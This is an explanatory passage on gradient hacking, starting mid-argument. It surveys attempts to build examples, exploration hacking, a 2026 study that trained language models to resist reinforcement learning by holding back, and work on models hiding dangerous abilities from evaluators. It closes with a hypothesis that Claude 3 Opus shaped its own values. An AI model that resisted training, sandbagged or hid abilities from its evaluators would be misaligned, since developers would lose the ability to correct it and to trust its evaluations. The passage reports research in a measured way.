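A sharper penalty, k|g|, lasts longer. If k is greater than 2, the loss is lowest at exactly g = 0, where the check adds nothing to the loss, as in Hubinger's argument. But training happens in steps, which keep moving g slightly off 0. If k starts at 3 and each step is 0.01 times the gradient, the check still fails after several thousand steps. A real network would also have to link its check to every parameter that could change its goal, and it has no direct control over its own parameters.

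In 2021, members of the research group EleutherAI tried to build an example of gradient hacking by hand. The group's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* reports that they found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. A capable network might still find a method they missed, but the attempt suggests that gradient hacking is unlikely to arise by accident.

#### Experiments and recent models

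A model can influence its training more easily in reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own attempts at a task. If it never attempts something, training can't reward it for doing so. In another post called *Gradient hacking*, Ngo (2022) distinguishes this behaviour, now known as exploration hacking, from manipulating gradient descent itself. He describes gradient hacking as "a hypothesized phenomenon".

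*Exploration Hacking* (2026) investigates whether language models can learn to resist reinforcement learning by holding back. Researchers trained models to do this, and the resistance lasted for many training steps, though it sometimes failed and was easy to detect in the models' written reasoning. This shows that such resistance is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model directly on correct answers, appears to be harder to resist. The developers choose the answers, so a model can't avoid them by refusing to try. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) considers a model that hides dangerous abilities from its evaluators, who then fine-tune it to reveal them. The post argues that current models would find it hard to keep those abilities hidden, based on evidence about tamper resistance, which is a model's ability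 to withstand later changes to its parameters.

No published experiment appears to have found a part of a trained network that protects or enlarges its own role, except where researchers trained the model to behave that way. The most discussed candidate is Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026), by Fiora Starlight, notes that the model often went out of its way to explain its good intentions. If it also did this during reinforcement learning, any reward for those answers would have strengthened the intentions too. On this account, the model helped preserve its own good values.

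This is a hypothesis about how the model's behaviour arose, and testing it properly would require records from Anthropic's training. *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* reports an early experiment on part of it. Training GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to have a particular character made it explain its motives more. Developers can therefore produce the habit without gradient hacking. The experiment doesn't show whether the habit, once present, changes what a model learns next.
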